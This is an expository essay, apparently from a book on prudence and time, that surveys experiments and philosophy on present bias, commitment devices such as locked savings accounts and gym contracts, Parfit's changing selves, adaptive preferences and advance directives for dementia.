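Psychologists have tested whether people who feel closer to their future selves are more patient. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky had graduating students read either that people's identity changes a great deal at that time of life or that it stays much the same. Those who read about change were less willing to wait for a more valuable gift voucher. Hal Hershfield and colleagues (2011) used virtual reality to show young people a mirror image of themselves, either as they were or aged to look about 70. Those who saw the older face put more than twice as much of an imaginary $1,000 into a retirement account.

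The voucher experiment is closer to Parfit's idea, because it changed what the students believed about how much of themselves would last. Seeing an older face could work more simply, by reminding people that they will one day be old and need money. Both experiments were about money, so neither measured pure time preference.

*Future You* (2024) reports that chatting with a simulation of their older selves, generated by a large language model, reduced people's anxiety and increased their sense of continuity with their future selves. The study focused mainly on feelings and attitudes, such as optimism and self-esteem, and feeling closer to an older self isn't the same as choosing to wait for a larger reward. People may also have felt calmer because the older self they had just talked to seemed to have got through life all right.

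For Parfit's argument, it matters whether such experiences change people's actual connections with their future selves or only their sense of those connections. An hour with a chatbot won't give a woman of twenty the memories or character she will have at sixty. If she becomes more patient only because she overestimates how close she is to that older woman, Parfit's argument doesn't justify the change. But if the conversation leads her to make plans that she later carries out, it will have created some of the connections Parfit had in mind.

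## Savings accounts that lock the saver out

In 2003, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered some of its customers a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the customer had chosen. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and it asked for proof. The account paid 4% interest, the same as the bank's ordinary account, so a customer who could trust herself to leave money alone had no reason to want it.

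In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin report that 202 of the 710 customers randomly chosen to be offered a locked savings account opened one, or 28%. Another group got the same home visit about the importance of saving but no offer, and a third group got no visit.

After a year, average balances had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among customers assigned to get the offer than among those who got no visit. The difference was 81% of what the offer group had held at the start, but the estimate is imprecise and only just distinguishable from chance. The offer group's balances also rose by 288 pesos more than those of customers who got only the visit, but that difference could easily be chance. The offer group was 5.6 percentage points more likely than the visit-only group to have increased their savings at all, which is firmer evidence because a few very large savers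 can't distort it.

Most of the gain came from a minority of customers. Half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and just six of the 62 customers who had chosen a target sum reached it within the year. A follow-up paper, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), found that the gain had shrunk to 33% after 32 months and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Perhaps people needed the bank to keep prompting them, returned to their old habits, found better ways to tie up their money, or decided that the account didn't help.

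Some customers may have wanted to keep the money from somebody else. One woman who missed her goal complained that her husband wouldn't let her save, and married women who got the offer later reported having more say in household decisions. This can't be the whole explanation if some people also have trouble sticking to their own plans.

### Why people reverse their plans

A constant discount rate keeps even someone as impatient as Proximus to his plans. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) showed that this is a special case. In general, a person who is free to reconsider won't stick to the plan that looked best at the start, even if everything turns out as she expected. Economists call such choices time-inconsistent.

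The reason is that the weight she gives to a pleasure depends on how far away it is, and that distance keeps shrinking. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on his next birthday. If he gives the champagne extra weight because it is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches. If its weight depends on how soon it comes, it may grow. Write λ(t − τ) for the weight that a person at time τ gives to a pleasure at time t. Strotz proved that she will always confirm her earlier plans only if

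λ(t − τ) = k^(t − τ)

where k is a constant. This is Samuelson's constant discount rate again, with k equal to 1/(1 + r).

The American psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people and animals naturally discount in a different way. On his hyperbolic curve, a reward of size A after a delay D has the value

value = A / (1 + kD)

where k now measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a man can have 60 on day 10 or 100 on day 12. On day 0 he values the first at 60/11, or about 5.5, and the second at 100/13, or about 7.7, so he plans to wait. On day 10 he values them at 60 and about 33, so he takes the 60. His preference switches on day 8, when the smaller reward is two days away. Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, points out that a competitor could exploit such a person by repeatedly buying from him when he values things too little.

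The economist David Laibson popularized a simpler model in 1997, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used in 1968 to compare generations. In this model, the person discounts steadily but also multiplies everything after the present by a factor β:

V = w(0) + β × [δw(1) + δ²w(2) + δ³w(3) + …]

Here w(t) is her well-being t years from now and δ is an ordinary yearly discount factor. If β is less than 1, she has present bias, meaning she gives extra weight to the present compared with every later time.

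Suppose β is 0.7 and there is no other discounting, so δ is 1. The saver can have 100 units of well-being now or 120 next year. She values the 120 at 0.7 × 120 = 84, so she takes the 100. But if she considers the same choice a year earlier, both rewards lie in the future and she values them at 70 and 84, so she prefers the 120.

Before offering the accounts, Ashraf and colleagues asked customers whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, then whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or a larger sum in seven. About 27.5% were more patient about the later choice, as present bias predicts, but 19.8% were less patient about it. If careless answers are equally likely in both directions, they could explain most of the first group too. Still, women in the first group were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, while being in the second group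 didn't predict opening one. The link was weak and didn't hold for men. It also disappeared when the researchers asked about rice or ice cream instead of money, though these are closer to pleasures than money is.

### Ulysses and the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. Strotz quoted Ulysses's instructions at the head of his paper, and the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster later used Ulysses as the model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On Elster's account, Ulysses isn't perfectly rational, since a perfectly rational man could sail past without ropes. But he knows his weakness and achieves indirectly what such a man would have achieved directly.

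Economists use the term "commitment device" for anything that keeps a person from later reversing a choice. Ainslie reports that even pigeons and rats can learn to use devices whose only effect is to stop them from changing their choice later. He thinks such devices have limited use in everyday life, where people more often rely on a kind of bargaining with themselves. A drinker, for example, may refuse tonight's whiskey because he sees tonight's choice as a test of whether he will refuse on other nights.

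How much a commitment device is worth to a saver depends on whether she foresees that she will change her mind. A woman with a β of 0.7 who knows that she will take the 100 next year would give up as much as 84 − 70 = 14 units today to lock in the 120. If she wrongly expects to wait, she would give up nothing, because she sees no need for a lock. If she does lock in the 120, she would give up as much as 100 − 84 = 16 units to get out when the year is up.

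Ulysses knows that nothing he says while the Sirens are singing could be a good reason to untie him, whereas a saver who wants her money back might be tempted by something trivial or might need to repair her roof. The bank accepted hospital bills and death certificates as grounds for early withdrawal, but it couldn't list every good reason in advance, so the lock also takes away some useful flexibility.

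### Locks that are too weak

People may also know they have a problem but underestimate it. Suppose the same woman thinks her β is 0.8. She expects to value the 120 at 96 when the time comes, so she thinks a penalty of 5 for taking the 100 will stop her. In fact she will value the 120 at only 84. She takes the 100, pays the penalty and ends up with 95, which is 5 less than if she had never signed anything.

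This may have happened to many savers in a later Philippine trial. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied an account that required regular deposits and let customers choose their own penalty for missing them. It raised average savings by about three times as much as a version of the 2006 account offered to another group. Yet 55% of the people who opened it defaulted and paid penalties of about a day's wage. Most of them stopped right after the opening deposit, so bad luck seems an unlikely explanation. Customers who seemed more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties.

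An offer like this can therefore help on average while hurting most of the people who accept it. John mentions a contract for smokers in the Philippines that raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who signed it failed the nicotine test and lost their deposits.

### Contracts to go to the gym less

Economists have often treated the demand for commitment devices as proof that people know they are inconsistent, since a consistent person has no use for them. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose $80 for certain or $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, yet 49% chose it. Visits rose by about 3.5 among members who were then randomly assigned the second option.

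People who choose a commitment contract may not be trying to control themselves. Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than 12 times, and about a third chose that. Nearly half of the members who committed to going at least 12 times also committed to going fewer than 12 times. Someone might want either contract to control herself, but she can't sensibly want both for that reason.

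Members who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to succeed under the first contract and less likely under the second, so they hadn't simply misread the offers. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people judge unfamiliar offers somewhat randomly, or feel some pressure to accept what the researchers propose.

The researchers also told some members how often they had been going to the gym and that people there tend to overestimate their future visits. This made members less likely to commit to going more. That result is less damaging than it sounds, because a member who learns how weak her will is may realize that $80 won't be enough to get her there. The researchers estimated that members had a β of 0.55 but thought it was 0.84.

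The same doubt applies to the bank's customers. A friendly marketer had come to their homes, and opening an account took about $2, so some of them may have agreed out of politeness and then forgotten about it. But savings that people can't touch are a bigger stake than $80 from a researcher, and Carrera and colleagues allow that bigger stakes may lead to more careful choices. Experience may help too. In a study they cite, data-entry workers' choice of contracts matched their inconsistency only after they had tried the contracts repeatedly.

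In *Demand for Commitment in Credit and Saving Contracts*, Afzal, d'Adda and colleagues (2024) offered loans and savings plans to clients of a Pakistani microfinance lender. Many wanted contracts with fixed installments, but on average they had little interest in adding reminders or penalties. People may like a regular schedule without wanting penalties for breaking it.

### When going to the gym becomes a habit

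A gym visit can also change how much someone enjoys the next one. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy supposed that past consumption builds up a stock, which wears off with time:

next week's stock = (1 − d) × this week's stock + this week's consumption

where d is the share that wears off each week. The stock makes a person want more of the same thing. With a harmful habit such as smoking it also lowers her well-being, and with a good habit it raises it. Becker and Murphy assumed that people foresee all this and discount at a constant rate, so even an addict never reverses a plan merely because time has passed.

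Suppose a woman's stock halves each week, each gym visit adds 1 to it, and the well-being she gets from a visit is twice her stock minus 3. Her first visit is worth −3, the second −1, the third 0 and the fourth 0.5, and later ones approach 1. Twenty weekly visits add up to 12, so if she doesn't discount future well-being, she should start today.

But if she is present-biased, with a β of 0.7, starting today is worth −3 + 0.7 × 15 = 7.5 to her. Starting next week and going 19 times is worth 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, so she decides to wait. She makes the same comparison each week and keeps waiting until too few weeks remain for starting to be worthwhile. If she foresaw that one week's delay would turn into two, she would start today, because starting in two weeks is worth only 7.0.

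A small payment for going this week would get her started, and she would then keep going without being paid. Several experiments have tested whether paying people to go to the gym has this kind of lasting effect. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2009) found that students they had paid to go eight times in a month kept going more often afterwards. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy (2015) also found an increase after payments stopped, but much of it disappeared over the winter break. The model can explain this decline, because in the example a four-week break reduces a stock of 2 to about 0.1, which makes the next visit nearly as unpleasant as the first.

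Other results are less encouraging. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, paid workers at a large company to use its gym. The workers responded strongly, but the long-run effects were modest at best. The effects lasted longer in a group who could also pledge their own money to keep going, though only 12% of them did, according to John's review of such contracts. Carrera, Royer and colleagues, in *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, studied 836 new gym members and offered some of them $30 or $60 for going nine times in six weeks. The payments had little effect at the time and none later. Most of these programs lasted only a few weeks, so they don't rule out exercise becoming a habit, but it evidently doesn't become one as easily as the example suggests.

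### Whose verdict counts

A year ahead, the woman with a β of 0.7 thinks it better to wait for the 120, but on the day she thinks it better to take the 100. To decide whether a locked account is good for her, we have to decide which judgment to trust.

Many economists judge her life by her long-run plan, as if β were 1. She agrees with that plan except at the moment of choice, and the 100 doesn't give her more well-being just because it is immediate. Carrera and colleagues use this standard when they estimate that members who took the 12-visit contract lost $18.69 each on average, because many failed and gave up the $80. A subsidy of $1.90 per visit for everyone would have raised attendance by as much, with less effort.

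However, a long-run plan isn't always temporally neutral. Proximus's, for example, neglects his old age. If we trust the woman's plan because it gives her 120 instead of 100, we are relying on temporal neutrality, and the fact that she made it in advance gives us little further reason to trust it.

The British economist Robert Sugden objects that no self has the authority to overrule the others. The woman who makes the plan and the woman who breaks it are the same person at different times, and he sees no reason to call either the real one. He thinks economists should care about people's opportunities to get what they want at each time, whether or not their wants are consistent. His objection is a good reason not to assume that every indulgence is a mistake, since people may also plan to give up too much when the pleasure is far away. But it doesn't settle whether the bank should offer the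 account, because offering it lets the saver bind her later self, while refusing lets that later self get her way by default.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) tried to avoid choosing between selves. On their approach, one option is better for a person than another only if she would never choose the other when both are available, no matter when she makes the choice. The woman would choose 150 next year over 100 this year from either standpoint, because 0.7 × 150 is 105. She would never choose 90 next year over 100 this year. But for any later reward between 100 and about 143, her choices conflict and the method gives no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel allow us to set aside choices made through confusion, which could reduce the number of unranked cases. However, most commitment devices are meant for those cases, and calling present bias confusion would bring back the dispute they wanted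 to avoid.

Perhaps we could judge the lock by what savers do when it ends. Within a year, 110 of the accounts locked until a set date had reached that date, and the owners of 109 left their money in. This may not mean they endorsed the lock, because many of these accounts probably held only the opening deposit, which was hardly worth a trip to the bank.

In the follow-up survey, customers who had been offered the account were more likely to say they regretted spending money and wished they had saved it. Ashraf and colleagues take this as a sign that the account didn't make people save more than they wanted. But hindsight can be biased too. When a woman looks back on a fiesta she paid for, the pleasure is over but the money is still gone, so if she is future-biased she may regret the fiesta even if it was worth what she spent.

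## A young radical who will inherit an estate

Parfit (1984) describes a man who guards against a change in his beliefs, whereas a saver who locks up her money guards only against temptation. A young Russian nobleman of the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only if his wife agrees. He asks her to promise never to agree. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and he asks her to think that he no longer exists if he loses them.

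In middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

The older man may be as patient as anyone, so this isn't present bias, and his judgment isn't clouded either. Parfit contrasts him with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction distorts the smoker's judgment. But most of us think that someone whose judgment isn't distorted can release us from a promise we made to them. Likewise, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

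The wife therefore needs another reason to refuse, and Parfit thinks she may have one. She may feel that the young man she married has gone and that her husband is his later self, so nobody can release her from her promise. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had already argued that commitments bind less as the psychological connections between earlier and later selves weaken.

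Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the husband could use the same reasoning. On Parfit's account, nobody can make a promise on someone else's behalf. If the older man is too much of a stranger to release the wife from her promise, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. The wife has probably changed a good deal in twenty years too, so her own promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that if the young man has ceased to exist, she is his widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires. If both of them have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her, and Beck says nobody can tell whether these cancel out. Parfit's description may be true to how the wife feels, but it's hard to work out from it what she owes to whom.

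The example is also a poor guide to what is good for the husband, because the peasants have so much to gain. Suppose instead that a young man loves his estate, fears that he will become a socialist, and makes his wife promise never to let him give it away. Most readers would probably feel less loyalty to him.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a milder case. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. If he accepts, he can't change his mind later. He wants to accept, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Neither wish is corrupt or foolish. If getting what he wants is good for Fernando, we need to know which of his wishes to count.

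### Wishes a person has given up

The American philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a boy who wants to spend his fiftieth birthday riding a roller coaster. If he no longer likes roller coasters at fifty, hardly anyone would say that his boyhood wish gives him a reason to ride one. But a theory that counts every desire a person has ever had seems to imply that he has such a reason.

Counting only today's desires doesn't work either. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) gives the example of a man who wants to play pushpin, a trivial game, but from tomorrow will want poetry for the rest of his life. He would clearly be worse off with a lifetime of pushpin than with a lifetime of poetry. According to Heathwood, such cases led Brandt to give up the desire theory, which he had once defended. Some desire theorists instead count the desires people would have if they were fully informed,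 but fully informed people can change their minds too.

Heathwood answers by counting a desire only if the person has it when it comes true. The roller coaster is then worth nothing to the man of fifty, who no longer wants to ride it, and years of poetry outweigh a day of pushpin if the person wants each at the time.

Many old wishes lapse without any such rule. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises tonight probably wants to only if she still feels like it then. Parfit is interested in desires without this condition. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. He has no wish to write poems now, and it is hard to believe that having wanted to for so long gives him a strong reason to write them.

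In another of his examples, a man spends fifty years working to save Venice and paying into a fund for it, then becomes absorbed in something else. Suppose his desire to save the city had a strength of 8 and his new passion has a strength of 10, but he has only five years left to live. If we multiply strength by duration, the old desire totals 8 × 50 = 400 and the new one 10 × 5 = 50. Stopping his payments would then be worse for him, although he will never again care what happens to Venice.

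A desire theorist can avoid this by ignoring past desires, but Parfit thinks that doing so creates a serious problem. If it matters that a desire is past, it might also matter that a desire hasn't yet begun, so the theorist needs a new reason for telling people to provide for desires they don't have yet.

One could reply that the man has changed his mind, and that nobody has to act on a judgment he now rejects. This reply applies to a former communist who now thinks communism is wrong, but not to Parfit's poetry or to the man who thinks Venice is as beautiful as ever.

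Other desire theorists accept that people can still have some reason to fulfill desires they have abandoned. Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that fulfilling one is good for the person, and that the benefit goes to the past self who had it. Dorsey also believes that people can benefit their past selves, but he thinks that prudence requires treating past and future alike only for the success or failure of long-term projects. On his view, the man of fifty has no reason to ride the roller coaster just because he once wanted to, but he might have a reason to finish a dictionary that he worked on for thirty years. This matches most people's reactions fairly well, perhaps because people have already put effort into an abandoned project but not into an idle wish.

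*Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) argues that people do not benefit when a desire they had about the future is satisfied after they have abandoned it. At 21, Gary loves Japanese culture and joins a Japanese company in the hope of living in Japan. By his late twenties he no longer cares either way, and at thirty the company sends him there for two years. It seems wrong to say that he is better off because his old wish came true. The paper does allow that people can benefit from present desires about the past. Helen sang karaoke as a student without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. If she did, she is better off at fifty.

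Gary's case is persuasive partly because he gave up so little for Japan. If he had spent nine years learning the language at night and turned down other careers, more people might feel that the posting had some value for him.

### Values a person expects to acquire

Parfit takes an example from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel about a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions. In twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He could treat both sets of values as tastes and keep his options open. Or he could refuse to give his later values any weight because he is sure they are worthless.

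If the young radical has to care equally about fulfilling all his present and future desires, he shouldn't sign a petition that might seriously embarrass his more conservative middle-aged self, unless the benefits now are large enough. Parfit thinks nobody can treat an ideal this way. To do so, the young man would have to give as much weight to what he finds contemptible as to what he thinks justified.

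The young man might expect to get wiser with age, and so defer to his older self. Parfit answers that if he already thinks his later view will be better justified, he has in effect changed his mind now. He might instead ask why his present opinion should be the right one. Parfit finds this worry hard to dismiss, but many other people are as likely to be right as the young man is, so by the same reasoning he should give weight to their values as well as those of his older self.

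This is a strong argument about what the young man can rationally do, but we learn less from it about what will be good for him. He may be right to give away his estate even if doing so leaves his older self worse off.

To measure this, we need to know how well off someone is at each time when his attitudes change. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual*, puts numbers on Nagel's example. A man lives adventurously when young and quietly when old, and at each age he has an attitude to both halves of his life:

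| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| What he thinks when young | 10 | −5 |
| What he thinks when old | −3 | 7 |

We could add across the rows, counting everything he cares about at each age, which gives him 5 when young and 4 when old. We could also add down the columns, counting everything he ever thinks about each half of his life, which gives his youth 7 and his old age 2. The philosopher Krister Bykvist prefers to count only what the radical thinks of each half while living it, which gives his youth 10 and his old age 7.

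Bykvist supports this with the case of a person who dislikes both halves of her life when young, at −2 and −4, and likes both when old, at 2 and 4. Each column sums to zero, so adding down the columns shows no improvement, yet her life has surely got better. Adding across the rows fails similarly for someone who, when young, dislikes her youth and looks forward to old age, and who, when old, enjoys old age but hates the memory of her youth.

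Moreno replies that these intuitions depend on what the other numbers mean. Suppose a young man loves grapes and knows that he will dislike them when he is old. He doesn't really care whether he gets grapes when he is old, and only means that he would like some now. If people's attitudes to other times of life are like this, Bykvist is right to leave them out. But a young man may really mind how he will live later, and then it is arbitrary to ignore this when we ask how well he is doing. Moreno concludes that how well off he is at a given age, which the rows show, is a separate question from how good that part of his life is for him, which the columns show.

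The young nobleman cares now about what will happen to the land when he is middle-aged. On Bykvist's view, giving it away doesn't make him better off at any time, although Bykvist allows that it may count towards the value of his whole life. On Moreno's view, he is already better off if the peasants will get the land. His well-being then depends on the future, as the trophy winner's does, but ignoring his desire would leave out what he cares about most.

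### Choices that create new desires

Fernando's values will change whatever he does about his pension, but sometimes the choice itself changes a person's values. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist considers someone who will wish he were single if he marries and wish he were married if he stays single. Pettigrew describes a writer, Cheragh, in the same position. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will think it wasn't worth writing. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

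Bykvist argues that a person's feelings about a life he never leads are irrelevant. Suppose that if the man marries, he will rate marriage at 3 and single life at 6. If he stays single, he will rate single life at 5 and marriage at 8. We should ignore the 6 and the 8, since they are his ratings of the life he isn't living. That leaves 3 for marriage and 5 for single life, so he should stay single, even though he will always think marriage would have been better. This advice helps when he can predict how he will feel.

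In other cases, a person can't know beforehand what the change will be like. The American philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have a single chance to become a modern vampire, immortal and very strong, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and family have all done it already, and they tell you it's fabulous. But you can't know what it's like until you become one, and their enthusiasm may come from being vampires. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't learn any other way and also changes what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a child.

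She argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each future and picking the one they prefer. She proposes that they choose for the sake of discovery instead. A woman might have a child because she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she will become, whether or not she will enjoy it.

This describes some people's reasons well, but it gives little help in deciding. A woman who stays childless also finds out what that life is like, and many discoveries aren't worth making, such as what it is like to be addicted to heroin. To tell a good discovery from a bad one, we seem to need the information that Paul says people lack.

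Pettigrew replies that decision theory can treat this ignorance like any other. A woman may not know how good parenthood would be for her, but she can estimate it roughly from other people's lives. If she thinks there is a 70% chance it would be worth 9 to her and a 30% chance it would be worth 2, its expected value is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. If childlessness is worth 6, she should have the child.

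Paul answers that a person who bases such a personal decision on statistics isn't being authentic, because she has put aside her own point of view. This seems overstated, since people consult their friends about marriage and still decide for themselves. But Pettigrew's reply solves only part of the problem. The 9 is what parenthood would be worth by the values she would have as a parent, and she still has to decide whether to care about that now, when she doesn't share those values.

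### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to treating these changes as the result of a single choice. People usually come to value things slowly and by their own work. A student who signs up for a class on classical music may find most of it dull, but she goes because she has an inkling that there is something in the music she can't yet hear. Callard holds that this gives her a special kind of reason, which she already acts on but will understand properly only when she has succeeded. The student therefore judges her present taste by the taste she is trying to acquire.

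On this account, a couple who spend years wondering about children, looking after their nephews and saving for a larger house are already becoming parents in some respects, so they don't choose blindly. They also have more reason to heed their later values than the nobleman has to heed his, because they are working towards those values, while he is trying to avoid developing his.

Pettigrew describes a borderline case. Giang values seriousness in everything and can't understand why anyone cares for frivolity. But he would like to be a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail, and he knows that his preferences will shift if he spends more time with her. Callard's student has some idea of what she is missing, while Giang seems to have none. He may admire Gail's frivolity without seeing the point of it. Still, wanting to change seems to be a good reason for him to see her more often, so perhaps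 one's idea of what one is missing doesn't have to be very clear.

Aspiration doesn't guarantee that the new values are better. A recruit to a cruel sect can also work hard to see the world as its elders do, and feel that he only dimly understands their view so far. Callard's account has little to offer people whose lives change suddenly, for example through an unplanned pregnancy.

### Weighing the selves against each other

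Pettigrew took up the subject after trying for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued his time with friends, but he had watched other people become parents and come to prefer time with their children. He proposes that people in this position should treat themselves as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. They should score each option by each self's values, take a weighted average of the scores, and choose the option with the highest average. If outcomes are uncertain, they should also weight the possible outcomes by their probabilities.

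Suppose a man is deciding whether to stay childless or to change his life by adopting. Staying scores 8 by his present values and 6 by the values he will have later if he stays. Changing scores 4 by his present values and 9 by those he will have as a parent. If his present self has a weight of w and his later self has the rest, then

staying = 8w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 2w

changing = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

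Changing scores higher than staying when 9 − 5w is greater than 6 + 2w, that is, when the present self's weight, w, is less than 3/7, or about 0.43. With equal weights, staying scores higher, by 7 to 6.5. If w is 0.3, changing scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.6.

Counting past selves can change the result. Suppose the man spent his twenties determined never to have children, and by those values staying scores 9 and changing scores 2. If that past self gets a weight of 0.2, and the present and later selves split the remaining 0.8 in the same proportions as before (0.24 and 0.56), staying now wins by 7.08 to 6.40. Pettigrew thinks that people can be obliged to give some weight to their past values, particularly when they now benefit from sacrifices their earlier selves made. This would give the Venice Fund a stronger claim on its former supporter if he still benefits from a sacrifice his younger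 self made for him.

The calculation assumes that a point means the same to each self. If parenthood makes a man feel everything twice as strongly, his later scores should perhaps be 12 and 18. Changing then scores higher whenever w is below 0.6. With equal weights it scores 11 against 10, which reverses the decision even though each self still prefers the same option as before.

Pettigrew considers several ways of finding a common scale. One is to give each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. This is easy, but it hides any real difference in how much the selves care, so a mild preference can count as much as a passion. Another is to match the two scales using something whose importance hasn't changed, such as the difference between having a toothache and not having one. This seems more promising, although the more a person changes, the less certain we can be that anything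 has stayed the same.

The man also has to set the weights. He might base them on how long each self lasts, or on how closely it is connected to him now. If he bases them on what he cares about today, his present values influence the result twice. The weights may also shift as he ages. Suppose that giving away the estate scores 10 for the young nobleman and 2 for the older one, that keeping it scores 0 and 8, and that whichever of them is deciding gives himself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. For the young man, giving beats keeping by 7.6 to 2.4, so he signs the document. For the older man, keeping beats giving by 5.6 to 4.4, so he asks his wife to revoke it. Both have followed the method correctly, so it doesn't help her decide whether to do so.

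Parfit's argument about ideals is a deeper objection. A man deciding between friends and children can reasonably average because he thinks well of both, but a man who believes that large estates are theft can't easily give a landlord's view 30% of the weight merely because he will be the landlord. He could still count his older self's comfort and disappointment, as he would anyone's, without counting his older self's opinion that the estate should stay in the family.

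### Sour grapes

Pettigrew's example of Deborah suggests that the later self doesn't always know best, so people shouldn't decide just by asking which choice they would be glad to have made. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives a child now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will come to love that child, prefer having had him to having any other, and be glad she didn't wait. If she waits, she will presumably love the other child and be glad about that. She therefore can't decide by asking which choice she would be glad to have made, and the danger of cancer gives her an obvious reason to wait.

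Governments face a similar problem when deciding whether they may nudge people towards a choice. One test is whether those people approve by their own standards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a worry raised by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values.

Jon Elster described the most troubling version in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing why. Suppose a girl wants to be a doctor and would rate that life at 9 and a life of housework at 3. Her family forbids her to study. By thirty she rates housework at 8 and says that medicine never suited women. If we judge by her later preferences, her family has done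 her little harm, and it benefited her by ending her wish early.

We can't solve this by rejecting every preference that grew out of a lack of options. A pianist who loses the use of a hand may come to love teaching, and it would be insulting to tell her she doesn't know her own mind. Everyone's wants adapt to some extent to what is possible. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately shape their desires to suit their circumstances, as the Stoics recommended. He thinks people who adapt as the fox does tend to devalue what they can't have, while those who adapt deliberately find more to value in what they can have.

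This suggests asking what good the person now sees in the life she has and the one she gave up. The pianist can say what she enjoys about teaching and still admit that she misses playing, whereas the woman who gave up medicine has mostly found fault with it. We can also ask what she would do if the option came back. If a medical school offered her a place and she wanted to go at once, her contentment was probably sour grapes. If she still preferred to stay at home, we should be slower to dismiss her contentment, although after twelve years she might refuse only because she had lost her confidence.

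Deliberate adaptation is harder to assess. Suppose a would-be astronaut can either train for ten years or give up that wish and come to want, just as strongly, a job she can easily get. If fulfilling a desire is equally good no matter when the desire arises, she should be indifferent or prefer the easier route. Dorsey thinks it is more prudent to pursue the desires she already has. Heathwood (2024) argues against him in *From the Perspective of Prudence*. Dorsey's view seems sensible if she is giving up on the first day, but less so if she has already failed the medical examination three times.

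The nobleman's wife could put similar questions to her husband. An heir can come to like his estate by getting used to what he has, much as the fox came to dislike the grapes. If he tells her that the peasants on a neighboring estate lost their land to moneylenders within five years, he has learned something his younger self would have wanted to know, and she has a reason to reconsider. If he can say only that everyone grows out of socialism, he gives her no new reason, because his younger self predicted this change when he asked for her promise.

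## An advance directive and a contented patient with dementia

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, jumped around in her mystery novel and didn't seem to remember anyone's name. To his surprise, Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Nobody could have discussed a change of mind with her, as the nobleman's wife can with her husband.

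In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what we should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed an advance directive, a document giving instructions for her medical care in case she could no longer decide for herself. Suppose she used it to refuse all life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* includes a version of the case in which she now has pneumonia. Antibiotics would probably cure it.

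According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual legal view is that doctors should follow the directive. If a patient left no instructions, doctors should try to work out what she would have decided. If they can't, they should ask what would be best for her in general. These rules suit people who have permanently lost consciousness, because such people, unlike Margo, have no present pleasures or wishes that could conflict with their instructions.

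Unlike the nobleman, Margo can't weigh what she used to want against what she wants now, so someone else has to decide whether to judge the antibiotics by what they do for the rest of her days or by what she once thought would make her life a good one.

### How life feels and what makes it good

Dworkin uses the term "experiential interests" for people's interests in how their lives feel, such as enjoying a meal or not being bored. Critical interests are interests in the things one values coming about, whether or not one experiences them. A father has a critical interest in his children doing well, for example, and a sailor may have one in the survival of a beautiful wooden boat.

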